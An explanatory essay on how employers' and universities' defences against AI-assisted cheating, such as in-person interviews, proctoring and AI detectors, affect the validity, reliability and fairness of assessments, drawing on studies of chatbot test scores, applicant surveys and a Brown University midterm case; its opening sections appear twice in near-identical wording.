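# How defences against AI cheating affect the validity and fairness of assessment

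## What do validity and fairness mean in an assessment?

An assessment gives people a task and turns what they do into a score, a grade or a decision. Examinations, coursework essays, aptitude tests and job interviews are all assessments. Many rely on people doing the task alone at home, and general-purpose AI models can now do much of that work for them. Employers, universities and examining bodies have responded with defensive changes, which are changes made to an assessment mainly to stop AI-assisted cheating. Whether such a change improves the assessment depends on what the old version measured and what the new one measures.

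Until last year, a hypothetical insurance company sent every applicant for a trainee post a forty-minute test of numerical reasoning, which they took online at home. Scores then rose so steeply that the recruiters suspected chatbots and dropped the test. Applicants now have an informal half-hour chat with the head of the department. The company knows who is answering and can be fairly sure that no software is answering for them, but it no longer asks everyone the same questions or scores the answers on one scale. One applicant may talk about spreadsheets and the next about the town where she and the manager both grew up, and numerical reasoning may never come up.

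### The measures

Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so it is a property of the conclusion rather than of the test. Suppose the applicant scores 82 out of 100 at home. Concluding that she can reason with figures requires different evidence from concluding that she will make a good claims handler. If a chatbot supplied 30 of those 82 marks, the score supports neither conclusion, even though the test is unchanged.

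Predictive validity is narrower and means the correlation between an assessment score and a later outcome, such as job performance or degree results. At 0 the score doesn't help predict the outcome, and at 1 it predicts the outcome perfectly. Correlations in hiring are well below 1. SIOP, the American society of work psychologists, reports averages of .42 for structured interviews and .31 for tests of cognitive ability. With a correlation of .30, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if you chose by coin toss. This advantage is modest for one hire but becomes large over several hundred.

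Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another examiner, another set of questions or another day. If two managers separately interview the same applicants and their ratings correlate at .50, roughly half the variation in either manager's ratings comes from differences between the applicants. The rest comes from the manager, the questions and the hour. Low reliability reduces predictive validity because noise predicts nothing. The observed correlation equals the correlation a noise-free score would have, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the noise-free correlation is .50, a reliability of .81 gives an observed correlation of .45, and a reliability of .36 gives .30. A company whose interviews became that much less consistent would lose a third of their predictive validity, even if the questions still tested the same ability. High reliability does not guarantee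 validity, however. If every applicant pasted the questions into the same chatbot, the scores would hardly change from week to week, but they would measure the chatbot's ability instead of the applicants'.

A subgroup difference, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). If one group averages 52, another averages 48 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.4. Adverse impact is a markedly lower pass or hiring rate for one group than for another, and it depends on the pass mark as well as on *d*. If the scores in this example follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 52, half of the higher-scoring group passes, compared with about 34% of the other. At a pass mark of 39, the rates are 90% and 82%. At 65, they are roughly 10% and 4.5%, so the lower-scoring group passes less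 than half as often.

American regulators set a numerical threshold for "markedly". Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The pass marks of 52 and 65 fail this rule, while the pass mark of 39 satisfies it. Under the same guidelines, an employer with two procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact.

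The guidelines' legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that they violate the Constitution by pressing employers into racial discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed them from the rules for federal hiring, though it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, remains in force. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it to challenge a practice with adverse impact. On the Justice Department's narrower reading, a claimant has to identify another method that would serve the employer equally well with less unequal results. An employer that has just replaced a test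 with a chat already has records for comparing the two methods, which may help or hurt its case.

Adverse impact concerns outcomes, but test developers usually mean something else by fairness. ETS, the American organisation that produces the TOEFL and GRE tests, derives its definition from validity and quotes the testing profession's joint standards: "fairness is a fundamental validity issue". Roughly, an assessment is fair when the same score supports the same conclusion whoever earned it. By this definition, an arithmetic test in needlessly difficult English is unfair to people who learned English late, because it understates their arithmetic, even if a generous pass mark lets nearly everyone through. Pass rates can also differ because schools taught two groups unequally well. The scores may then be accurate, and the unfairness is in the schooling.

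### How a score goes wrong

A score can mislead in two basic ways, both described in the National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a study of testing in American schools. It can reflect more than the ability being assessed, which specialists call construct irrelevance, or it can leave out important parts of that ability, which they call construct underrepresentation. The construct is whatever the assessment is supposed to measure. Construct irrelevance occurs when a chatbot's skill affects the score on a home test, or when a candidate's accent affects an interview score or their handwriting affects a history exam score. A driving test without a right turn across traffic is an example of construct underrepresentation.

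AI-assisted cheating is mainly a problem of irrelevance, because the score partly reflects ability that isn't the test-taker's. Many defensive changes remove this irrelevance but introduce others, or stop assessing part of the construct. Suppose a university replaces a take-home essay with a handwritten one in an exam hall. Students can no longer use a chatbot, but their handwriting speed now affects the score, and the exam no longer tests finding sources or revising a draft, which the course may have set out to teach. The insurance company's chat has the same defect. The manager hears the applicant's own words, but he also notices her accent and how at ease she is with strangers, and he learns little about her arithmetic.

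These new irrelevant factors seldom affect all applicants equally. Some disabilities make people write slowly, and accents vary with class and country of birth. An error that looks random across all applicants can therefore consistently lower the scores of one group.

### Supervision and structure

Public debate about AI and cheating tends to confuse supervision with structure, though they have little to do with each other and an assessment can have either one alone. An assessment is supervised when someone controls who answers and what help they use (the hiring literature says "proctored" and "unproctored"). It is structured when everyone gets the same job- or course-related questions and the assessors score the answers on a scale fixed in advance. Supervision bears on who did the work, while structure bears on whether the assessors measured everyone alike.

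| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised** | Invigilated exam with a mark scheme; face-to-face interview with set questions and a rating scale | Informal chat in the manager's office |
| **Unsupervised** | Online aptitude test at home | Cover letter that a recruiter reads and likes or does not like |

The insurance company moved from the bottom left to the top right, gaining supervision but losing structure. The threat from chatbots didn't require it to give up structure. It could have moved straight up the left-hand column by giving the same test in a room with an invigilator, or by asking every applicant the same questions in person. I suspect it made the change it did because "in person" sounds rigorous.

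## What do validity and fairness mean in an assessment?

An assessment gives people a task and turns what they do into a score, a grade or a decision. Exams, coursework essays, aptitude tests and job interviews are all assessments. Many of them rely on people doing the task alone, at home, and general-purpose AI models can now do much of that work for them. Employers, universities and examining bodies have responded with defensive changes, which are changes made mainly to stop AI-assisted cheating. Whether such a change improves an assessment depends on what the old version measured and what the new one measures.

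Suppose that until last year an insurance company gave every applicant for a trainee post a forty-minute test of numerical reasoning, which they took online at home. Scores then rose so steeply that the recruiters suspected applicants were using chatbots, and they replaced the test with an informal half-hour chat with the head of the department. The company now knows who is answering and can be fairly sure that no software is answering for them. But it has lost the consistency of the test, in which everyone answered the same questions and was scored on one scale. One applicant may now talk about spreadsheets and the next about the town where she and the manager both grew up, and numerical reasoning may never come up.

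### The measures

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so it is a property of the conclusion, not of the test. Suppose the applicant scores 82 out of 100 at home. The conclusions "she can reason with figures" and "she will make a good claims handler" need different evidence. If a chatbot supplied 30 of those 82 marks, the score supports neither conclusion, even though the test is unchanged.

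Predictive validity is a narrower concept, the correlation between an assessment score and a later outcome such as job performance or degree results. At 0 the score is no help in predicting the outcome, and at 1 it predicts the outcome perfectly. Correlations in hiring are well below 1. SIOP, the American society of work psychologists, reports averages of .42 for structured interviews and .31 for tests of cognitive ability. If the correlation is .30 and both scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will turn out to be the better worker about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. This advantage is modest for a single hire but becomes large over several hundred.

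Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another examiner, another set of questions or another day. If two managers separately interview the same applicants and their ratings correlate at .50, then roughly half the variation in either manager's ratings comes from the applicants. The rest comes from the manager, the questions and the hour. Low reliability reduces predictive validity. The observed correlation equals the correlation that a noise-free score would have, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the noise-free correlation is .50, a reliability of .81 lowers it to .45, and a reliability of .36 lowers it to .30. A company whose reliability fell from .81 to .36 would therefore lose a third of its predictive validity, even if it still asked about exactly the same ability. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. If every applicant pasted the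 questions into the same chatbot, the scores would hardly change from week to week, but they would reflect the chatbot's ability instead of the applicants'.

A subgroup difference, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' average scores, expressed in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). If one group averages 52 and another 48, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.4. Adverse impact is a markedly lower pass or hiring rate for one group than for another, and it depends on the pass mark as well as on *d*. If the scores in this example are bell-shaped, half of the higher-scoring group and about 34% of the other reach a pass mark of 52. At a pass mark of 39 the rates are 90% and 82%, so the groups have similar chances of passing. At 65 they are roughly 10% and 4.5%, so the lower-scoring group is less than half as likely to pass.

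American regulators define "markedly" with a numerical threshold. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, published by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Of the pass marks 39, 52 and 65, only 39 satisfies this rule. The guidelines also require an employer with two procedures of substantially equal validity to use the one with less adverse impact.

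The guidelines' legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that they violate the Constitution because they pressed employers into racial discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed them from the rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, has not been repealed. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it to challenge a practice with adverse impact. On the Justice Department's narrower reading, a claimant has to identify another method that would serve the employer equally well with less unequal results. An employer that has just replaced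 a test with a chat already has records for comparing the two, which may help or hurt its case.

Adverse impact concerns outcomes, but test developers usually mean something else by fairness. ETS, the American organisation that produces the TOEFL and GRE tests, derives its definition from validity and quotes the statement in the testing profession's joint standards that "fairness is a fundamental validity issue". Roughly, an assessment is fair when the same score supports the same conclusion about anyone who earns it. An arithmetic test in needlessly difficult English understates the arithmetic ability of people who learned English late, so it is unfair even if the pass mark is low enough for nearly everyone to pass. Conversely, if pass rates differ because schools taught two groups unequally well, the scores may be accurate, and the unfairness lies in the teaching.

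### How a score goes wrong

A score can reflect more than the ability being assessed, or it can leave out important parts of that ability. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a study of testing in American schools, treats these as the major threats to validity. Specialists call the first construct irrelevance and the second construct underrepresentation; the construct is whatever the assessment is supposed to measure. The score of a home test should not reflect a chatbot's skill, just as an interview score should not reflect accent and a history exam mark should not reflect handwriting. A driving test held entirely in a car park has the second problem, because it leaves out driving on the road.

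AI-assisted cheating is mainly a problem of irrelevance, because the score partly reflects somebody else's ability. Many defensive changes remove this irrelevance but introduce others, or leave part of the construct unmeasured. Suppose a university replaces a take-home essay with a handwritten one in an exam hall. This removes the chatbot, but handwriting speed now affects the score, and the exam doesn't test finding sources or revising a draft, which the course may have set out to teach. The insurance company's chat has the same problem. The manager hears the applicant's own words, but he also hears her accent and notices how comfortable she is with strangers, and he learns little about her arithmetic.

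These new irrelevant factors seldom affect all applicants equally. Some disabilities slow people's writing, and accents vary with class and country of birth. An error that looks random across all applicants can therefore consistently lower one group's scores.

### Supervision and structure

Public debate about AI and cheating tends to confuse supervision with structure, though an assessment can have either without the other. An assessment is supervised when someone controls who answers and what help they use (the literature on hiring says "proctored" and "unproctored"). It is structured when everyone gets the same job- or course-related questions and the assessors score the answers on a scale fixed in advance. Supervision helps show who did the work, while structure helps ensure that the assessors measure everyone alike.

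| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Invigilated exam with a mark scheme; face-to-face interview with set questions and a rating scale | Informal chat in the manager's office |
| Unsupervised | Online aptitude test at home | Cover letter that a recruiter judges by overall impression |

The insurance company replaced a structured but unsupervised test with a supervised but unstructured chat. Chatbots did not force it to give up structure. It could have had both by giving the same test in a room with an invigilator, or by asking every applicant the same questions in person and rating the answers on one scale. The EEOC guidelines already call for employers to administer and score selection procedures "under standardized conditions", which an informal chat does not provide.

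An assessment can be supervised and standardised and still not be valid. For example, an invigilated, standardised handwriting test would be a poor way to choose claims handlers. Supervision also comes in degrees. In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) question the common assumption that face-to-face exams are more cheating-proof than take-home assignments, and point to evidence of more third-party cheating in exams than in assignments.

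### Three kinds of defensive change

Some institutions leave the task alone and try to detect AI use afterwards, often with an AI detector, software that estimates whether a text was written by AI. The questions and marking stay the same, so this approach preserves structure. It does not improve supervision, because the assessor gets only an estimate of what happened while nobody was watching. Dawson and colleagues warn that a detector may pick out probable breaches but may also give assessors false confidence in everyone else. Suppose 30 students in 100 used AI, and the detector flags 15 of them and nobody else. The other 85 essays now look clean, although 15 of those students used AI. Before, the assessor had reason to be wary of all 100.

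Other defences move the task into a supervised room, which may be an exam hall, a test centre or the student's own bedroom under remote proctoring (software, sometimes with a human watcher, that monitors the test-taker through a webcam). This can leave the assessment's structure intact, but it changes the conditions, and the evidence on how those conditions affect scores is hard to interpret. Dawson and colleagues report that students do worse in remotely proctored exams than in unsupervised online ones, and that researchers infer from this that proctoring deters cheating. That may be right, but nerves or trouble with the software would also lower scores, and a lower average alone cannot distinguish between these causes. Dawson and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring catches cheats effectively, but they do know of some emerging evidence that it does not.

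The remaining option is to replace the task with human judgement, using an interview instead of a test or a conversation instead of an essay. The meeting itself provides supervision with little extra effort, but it is structured only if someone writes the questions and rating scale beforehand and trains people to stick to them. The fact that an employer now interviews everyone therefore doesn't show which column of the table it belongs in.

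### Why cheating matters

Dawson and colleagues, assessment researchers at Australian universities, ask why cheating is wrong and find weaknesses in the usual answers. One answer is that cheats gain an unfair advantage. Following an earlier critic, Bouville, they reply that this treats education as a race. When every student has to meet fixed standards, one student's unearned grade does not lower anyone else's, although it may devalue the degree. Another answer is that cheats miss out on learning, but so do students with part-time jobs, and nobody punishes them. An appeal to honesty does not justify surveillance either, because a student who refrains from cheating for fear of getting caught has not shown honesty. They conclude that cheating matters because it damages validity, since the university ends up certifying abilities that it has not seen.

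If the reason to fight cheating is that it damages validity, then cheating is one threat to validity among several, and in the view of Dawson and colleagues nobody has yet shown that it is the most important. An assessment that shuts out capable students also damages validity, so an institution should judge a remedy by its whole effect on validity. A remotely proctored exam, for example, may exclude enough people to do more damage than the cheating it prevents. A realistic take-home task may still be closer to the capability being assessed than a secure multiple-choice paper is, even if the task does nothing to prevent cheating.

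On this view, AI use becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity. If an assessment depends on students not using AI but cannot stop them, the fault lies in its design, and it is "not particularly useful for high-stakes assessment of learning". Universities should not set rules that students will probably break, because markers then judge the work on the false assumption that students followed them. Refusing credit for work that breaks the conditions is simply assessment, and further sanctions are for persistent or serious cases.

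The article is conceptual and presents no new data, so its conclusions depend on its reasoning. Its main author has declared past funding from Turnitin, which sells text-matching and AI-detection software, but none for this article. He criticises both kinds of product, so his argument hardly favours the company.

Dawson and colleagues' argument that "validity matters more than cheating" has weaknesses. They allow for sanctions but do not say how much deterrence validity needs. If students who are caught usually just lose a mark and resit, cheating carries little risk, more students may do it, and validity suffers in later years. They also count an assessment's consequences as part of its validity, so a ban on collaboration that discourages students from learning from each other counts as a loss of validity. With a meaning that broad, their claim is close to true by definition. It is clearer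 to use "validity" only for how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and to consider lost learning, expense and distress separately.

The larger difficulty is that they restrict their approach to standards-based systems, and hiring is not one. When ten people apply for one post, an applicant who cheats her way to the top of the list takes the place of someone honest. The complaint about unfair advantage, which they set aside for universities, therefore applies fully to hiring. Their central test still applies too, because a false ranking is also a failure of validity. Dropping the online test made sense for the insurance company only if a manager's impression predicts job performance better than the contaminated scores did, and that depends first on how contaminated the scores were.

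## How much does AI assistance distort unsupervised assessments?

How far chatbots distort a home test depends on how well they answer the questions and how many people use them. Researchers have measured chatbots' scores fairly well, but know much less about how many applicants use chatbots, because applicants have good reason not to admit it.

### What the models score

Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024), in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, review research from before ChatGPT in which unsupervised scores were only slightly higher than supervised ones and few applicants seemed to cheat. They also point out that cheating on a reasoning test was harder before chatbots, because an applicant had to find a willing friend who was better at the test.

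To see how much that would help, Hickman and his co-authors gave two commercial tests that employers use to screen graduates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in late 2023. The verbal test has 24 questions, each asking whether a statement about a passage is true, false or "cannot say". The quantitative test has 20 number series with a gap to fill, such as 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and a blank. The answer here is 16, because two series alternate, one rising by 5 and the other by 6. The researchers worded the request in six ways, tried two settings for the randomness of the output, and started a new conversation for every question. They compared the results with the scores of real applicants, 38,896 for the verbal test and 9,253 for the number series.

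| | Verbal score (of 24) | Percentile among applicants | Number series score (of 20) | Percentile among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.4 | 45th | 3.5 | 5th |
| GPT-4 | 19.5 | 95th | 6.3 | 12th |

The wording of the prompt made little difference to GPT-4's score on the verbal test. It scored at the 91st percentile when given only the question, and above the 99th when a worked example was added. Wording mattered more for GPT-3.5, which scored at the 9th percentile with only the question and between the 54th and 63rd with other prompts. GPT-3.5 was free at the time, while GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so paying for a subscription gave an advantage of about 50 percentile points on this test.

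Number series questions looked safe from AI assistance. Even after Hickman and colleagues made them multiple-choice and moved the missing number to the end, the models averaged only the 29th percentile. The researchers suspected that larger models would bring diminishing returns and that the best ones might already be near their limit.

In 2025 Hickman published a follow-up on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering, again using commercial tests for entry-level professional jobs. In *The days of unproctored testing may be over*, a Virginia Tech interview about the results, he calls the improvement over GPT-4 impressive and expects that "few, if any" unsupervised tests will stay safe. *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?* (2024) reports that an early version of o1 also did well on a less mechanical task, the Ennis-Weir test, in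 which people write an essay to show critical thinking. It averaged 24.33, above the undergraduates' average.

Current models are well beyond all of these, particularly in mathematics, so employers can no longer rely on AI doing badly at number series. Coursework is vulnerable too. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, reports that Laurent Lessard, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, believes AI can complete a semester-long college course in about two hours.

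Personality questionnaires are a different case, because they have no right answers to look up. An applicant who wants to cheat describes the person the employer seems to want, which psychologists call faking. Hickman and colleagues cite Phillips and Robie's *Can a computer outfake a human* as evidence that a language model told to make a good impression can outscore most people. That research also covered forced-choice questionnaires, in which applicants choose between statements instead of rating each one. But people could always fake a personality test without help, so a chatbot adds less here than it does on a reasoning test. Hickman and colleagues also list interviews among the assessments on which models score well, which should worry any employer who plans to replace a home test with a video call.

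### How many people use them

Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 job applicants in the third quarter of 2024 whether they had used generative AI on a standardised pre-hire assessment. Fewer than 3% said they had, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with other resources such as search engines. When they surveyed another 3,356 applicants a year later, reported use had risen.

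The same surveys tested warnings. In 2024 some applicants read a statement about the consequences of using AI, others read an educational message or an appeal to reasoning, and a control group read none. All three statements lowered reported use. The one about consequences did slightly better than the others, though the evidence for that difference is limited, and it also lowered reported use in 2025. But the surveys measured only what applicants admitted, and applicants who have just read about the penalties for using AI have as much reason to hide it as to avoid it. A warning is very easy to add and probably worth including, but its true effect may be smaller than the reported one.

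Other surveys give much higher figures. *Candidates & Gen AI*, by the recruitment company PeopleScout, reports that 20% of job seekers said they had used AI to complete an online test. Virginia Tech cites an industry survey in which nearly a third of applicants were using language models on unsupervised high-stakes tests. These figures could still be consistent with Robie's. Someone who has taken fifteen tests and used a chatbot on one of them counts as a user in a survey about job hunting, but would probably answer no if asked about a particular test. People may also be franker with a pollster than with the company assessing them. The higher figures deserve some suspicion, though, because firms that sell recruitment services have a commercial interest in the subject.

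The largest survey of students has a similar problem with definitions. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley, with colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney and Cornell, surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. About two-thirds had used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, or roughly 6% of all respondents. Chirikov told Kapoor, who interviewed him for the university, that the estimate is conservative. The researchers asked indirectly to make honesty easier, but students still had to recognise that what they did was against the rules. That can be unclear now that search engines put an AI-written summary above the results and grammar checkers offer to rewrite the whole page. The same uncertainty about what counts may account for some of the 19% in Robie's survey.

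Chirikov says that data from 2024 already feel like they come "from a past life". Other surveys that try to correct for college students' embarrassment have found that 20% to 34% admit to cheating with AI, though it isn't clear how often they did so.

In Chirikov's survey, students who were female, from low-income families or from underrepresented racial groups used AI less. Cheating was more common among daily AI users (26%) than monthly users (7%). Chirikov expects the income and race gaps in use to widen as the better models become more expensive. If so, unsupervised assessments will favour students who can afford the best assistant, and will show differences between groups that are unrelated to what students learned.

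### Did scores rise?

Since admissions of cheating are unreliable, test scores may be a better guide. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared large archives of applicants' results on two cognitive tests and one personality test from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero and went in no consistent direction. They also looked at age, since younger people use chatbots more, and still found no meaningful support for widespread AI-assisted cheating.

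Dabdoub and Pool's result fits Robie's low figure, but not a world in which a third of applicants paste in the questions and do as well as GPT-4. GPT-4's verbal score would lift an applicant of average ability to the 95th percentile, a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations. If 3% of applicants gained this much, the average of the whole pool would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. At 20% the rise would be about 0.3, and at a third about 0.5, which Dabdoub and Pool could hardly have missed. The average could also have stayed flat despite some cheating, if AI has made applying so easy that more weak candidates now apply. Even when the average is flat, a handful of cheats at the top of the ranking can take most of the jobs at an employer with few vacancies.

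Norrøne and Nordmo (2025), in *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, compared home and supervised test scores from the same 537 candidates in the Norwegian Armed Forces. Each candidate took one battery of ability tests at home and two more under supervision. The home scores agreed with the supervised scores about as well as the supervised scores agreed with each other, and they were no higher on average. Less than 1% of candidates had suspiciously high home scores, and large discrepancies also appeared between the two supervised batteries, where cheating is an unlikely explanation. About 5% of candidates reported technical trouble at home, which may have lowered some of their scores.

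This study has the best design of those here, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. It was published in February 2025, so the candidates took the tests in 2024 at the latest and possibly well before. Norrøne and Nordmo paid special attention to a word-similarity test because it was "moderately searchable", which suggests they were worried about search engines. Military candidates also take supervised tests during selection, and anyone who expected that had little to gain from an inflated score at home.

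### The midterm at Brown

Evidence from universities looks very different. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, allowed take-home exams for the first time in spring 2026, after a deadly classroom shooting there the previous December. According to Svrluga, 86 students signed up for his course on welfare economics and social choice, about three times the usual number. The midterm average was 96, compared with averages from the 60s to the 80s in earlier years, and nearly half the students scored 100. When Serrano and his teaching assistants gave the exam to ChatGPT, it solved one problem by an oddly roundabout method when a direct proof would have worked. Many students had used the same method.

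Serrano told the class that he suspected widespread cheating, invited them to prove him wrong, and made the final a three-hour in-person exam. Twenty-seven students then dropped the course, including 22 with perfect midterm scores. The remaining students averaged 48.6 on the final, and he voided the midterm.

The 47-point gap between the two averages is not a reliable measure of AI's effect, because the exams differed in more than supervision. Students had three hours for the final, and finals usually cover more material than midterms. Those who had enrolled expecting a take-home paper may not have prepared for anything else. The tripled enrolment probably also brought in people who were weaker at mathematics or less interested in it. Serrano came to suspect this too, and wondered whether the take-home exams had attracted them.

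The earlier averages allow a rough division of the fall. If an honest midterm would have averaged 75, the middle of the usual range, then unsupervised conditions added about 21 points. The other 26 points of the fall came from something else, such as a harder paper, a weaker class or students who had learned less than their predecessors. Choosing a different average from the usual range changes the split, but inflated midterm scores never explain the whole fall. A high score on the final was possible, since the best student scored 95 on both exams.

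The withdrawals are the most telling evidence. If "nearly half" means about 40 students, more than half of the perfect scorers left, compared with about one in nine of the other students. Some may have left for innocent reasons, such as protecting a grade average or being afraid to sit in a classroom after the shooting. But students who had mastered the material had the least to fear from a supervised exam and would normally be the last to leave. If most of those who left had depended on ChatGPT, the final average would have been even lower had they stayed. Brown was still looking into the case in July, and the evidence comes from one course with no comparison group.

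A much larger dataset supports the idea that AI can inflate unsupervised scores while students learn less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program whose placement test helps more than 400 American colleges decide which course new students should take. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it alone. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving objects on the screen. Anything that affected all students and questions equally, such as a change in the software, would not show up in this comparison.

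After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students became faster on word problems relative to graph problems, taking 11.6% less time by the end of eleven quarters. Supervised students did not speed up. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it, again relative to graph problems. If 60% of students originally got a word problem right, those changes would raise the figure to about 74% for unsupervised students and lower it to about 53% for supervised students. A college relying on the unsupervised result would place many students in courses they were not ready for.

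The fall under supervision is the less certain of the two. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the plausible range is a 2% to 44% drop in the odds. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. They infer it from the timing, the type of question and the effect of supervision, and it is hard to think of another cause that would fit all three. College students also spent 27% less time practising word problems by the end of the period, which would explain why they knew less in the exam room. Something similar may have happened at Brown, where the final average could be low partly because students learned less when ChatGPT did the work.

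Job tests and student tests may differ because the students' records run through 2025, when models were far better at mathematics than in 2023. Students also do the same kind of work every week and can form a habit of using AI, while an applicant takes a test once, often with less than a minute per question. That time limit protects employers less as chatbots get faster.

### Higher scores and predictive validity

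Employers care about average scores mainly because changes in them might affect predictive validity, but either can change without the other. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare a chatbot to a coach. Drawing on research into test coaching, they describe three scenarios for how a chatbot's help affects average scores and predictive validity, and they argue that the consequences can be good for employers as well as bad.

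The effect of assistance on an assessment depends on the kind of help, as the example of a human tutor shows. A tutor who gives some applicants the answers raises the average score and makes the scores worse predictors of job performance. If a fifth of applicants reach the 95th percentile this way regardless of their own ability, a predictive validity of .31 falls to about .23. A tutor who teaches applicants to reason better also raises the average, but the scores may predict as well as before because applicants keep that skill on the job. A tutor who only explains the instructions to people who have never seen such a test also raises their scores, and may improve predictive validity because the test no longer penalises unfamiliarity with its format.

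All of these would look the same to the insurance company that dropped its test when scores rose. Lievens and Dunlop rightly say that employers should find out which one they face, because each calls for a different response. But coaching describes some uses of AI better than others. It fits someone who practises interview answers with a chatbot the evening before, but not an applicant who pastes in 24 verbal questions and copies the replies. Copying has become the easier of the two as the models have improved.

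In a published reply, *A Consideration of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, Mirowska accepts that AI help can have benefits but argues that employers have to plan for it so that their selection process still assesses what the job requires. Otherwise, she warns, AI use can have a "sabotaging" effect on the prediction of job performance and, later, on working relationships and the organisation's climate. One can imagine colleagues expecting the fluency shown in an application and having to cover for a new hire who lacks it. But her piece is a commentary, and neither it nor the coaching scenarios include data on what happened to people after they were hired.

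Very few studies supply such data. Hickman and colleagues measured models' scores and called for research on how using models affects validity. Dabdoub and Pool measured averages, and Norrøne and Nordmo measured agreement between tests. Robie and colleagues come closest, because they examined applicants' potential job fit. They found no systematic relation between AI use and fit, except that people who turned to AI because of stress had slightly lower fit scores. However, potential fit is a forecast made at the hiring stage, not a measure of job performance. The result is also ambiguous, because AI may have made no difference, or weaker applicants may have used it to catch up with stronger ones, in which case equal scores would hide differences in ability.

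A direct study would be slow and difficult. The researcher would need to find out which applicants had used AI, something applicants conceal, and then wait a year or more for performance ratings. Only the people hired would have ratings, so the data would leave out applicants whom cheats had pushed off the shortlist. A company that began with its 2024 applicants would have useful ratings by now, but they would show the effect of chatbots that few applicants still use.

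## What is lost when employers fall back on interviews?

Many employers have gone back to meeting applicants in person without waiting to learn how well chatbot-assisted applicants do the job. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one in-person round, "just to make sure the fundamentals are there". Cisco and McKinsey have done the same, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots*, and a Dallas staffing firm estimated that the share of its clients asking for in-person interviews had risen from 5% to 30% in a year. McKinsey's rule of one face-to-face meeting before any offer dates from about the beginning of 2024, according to *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2025).

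Surveys also suggest that employers are turning to interviews, though their figures differ. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that applicants were genuine. Greenhouse sells hiring software, and its American sample had 665 recruiters and hiring managers. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) reports that a much higher share of organisations, 74%, were turning to in-person interviews to counter fraud, and that 81% were turning to video interviews. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, which asked a slightly different question, 90% of the 500 British and Irish respondents had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those had added another human interview (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated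 applications*). That is about 44% of the whole sample, and some of those extra interviews were presumably video calls.

### Two motives

One reason employers fall back on interviews is to stop applicants from reading out a chatbot's answers. Software can now transcribe an interviewer's question and show the applicant a reply off camera within seconds. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 32% of US hiring managers had caught someone reading from an AI-generated script. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment. That figure is a poor measure of how common cheating is, because it combines suspected and confirmed cases and includes employers with only one incident.

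The other motive is to prevent impersonation. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 job candidates, 6% admitted to interview fraud, meaning that they had posed as someone else or had someone else pose as them. An employer that hires an impostor may give a stranger access to its computer systems, which Gartner considers a far more serious risk than an ordinary bad hire.

These motives call for different remedies. To stop impersonation, an employer only has to check that the person who turns up is the person who applied, which doesn't require scoring anything. The insurance company that replaced its home test with a chat could have kept the test and checked the identity of everyone it meant to hire. Stopping AI-fed answers is harder because someone has to watch the applicant do the scored task. A face-to-face conversation meets both needs, which helps to explain its appeal, but a test taken on site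 does too.

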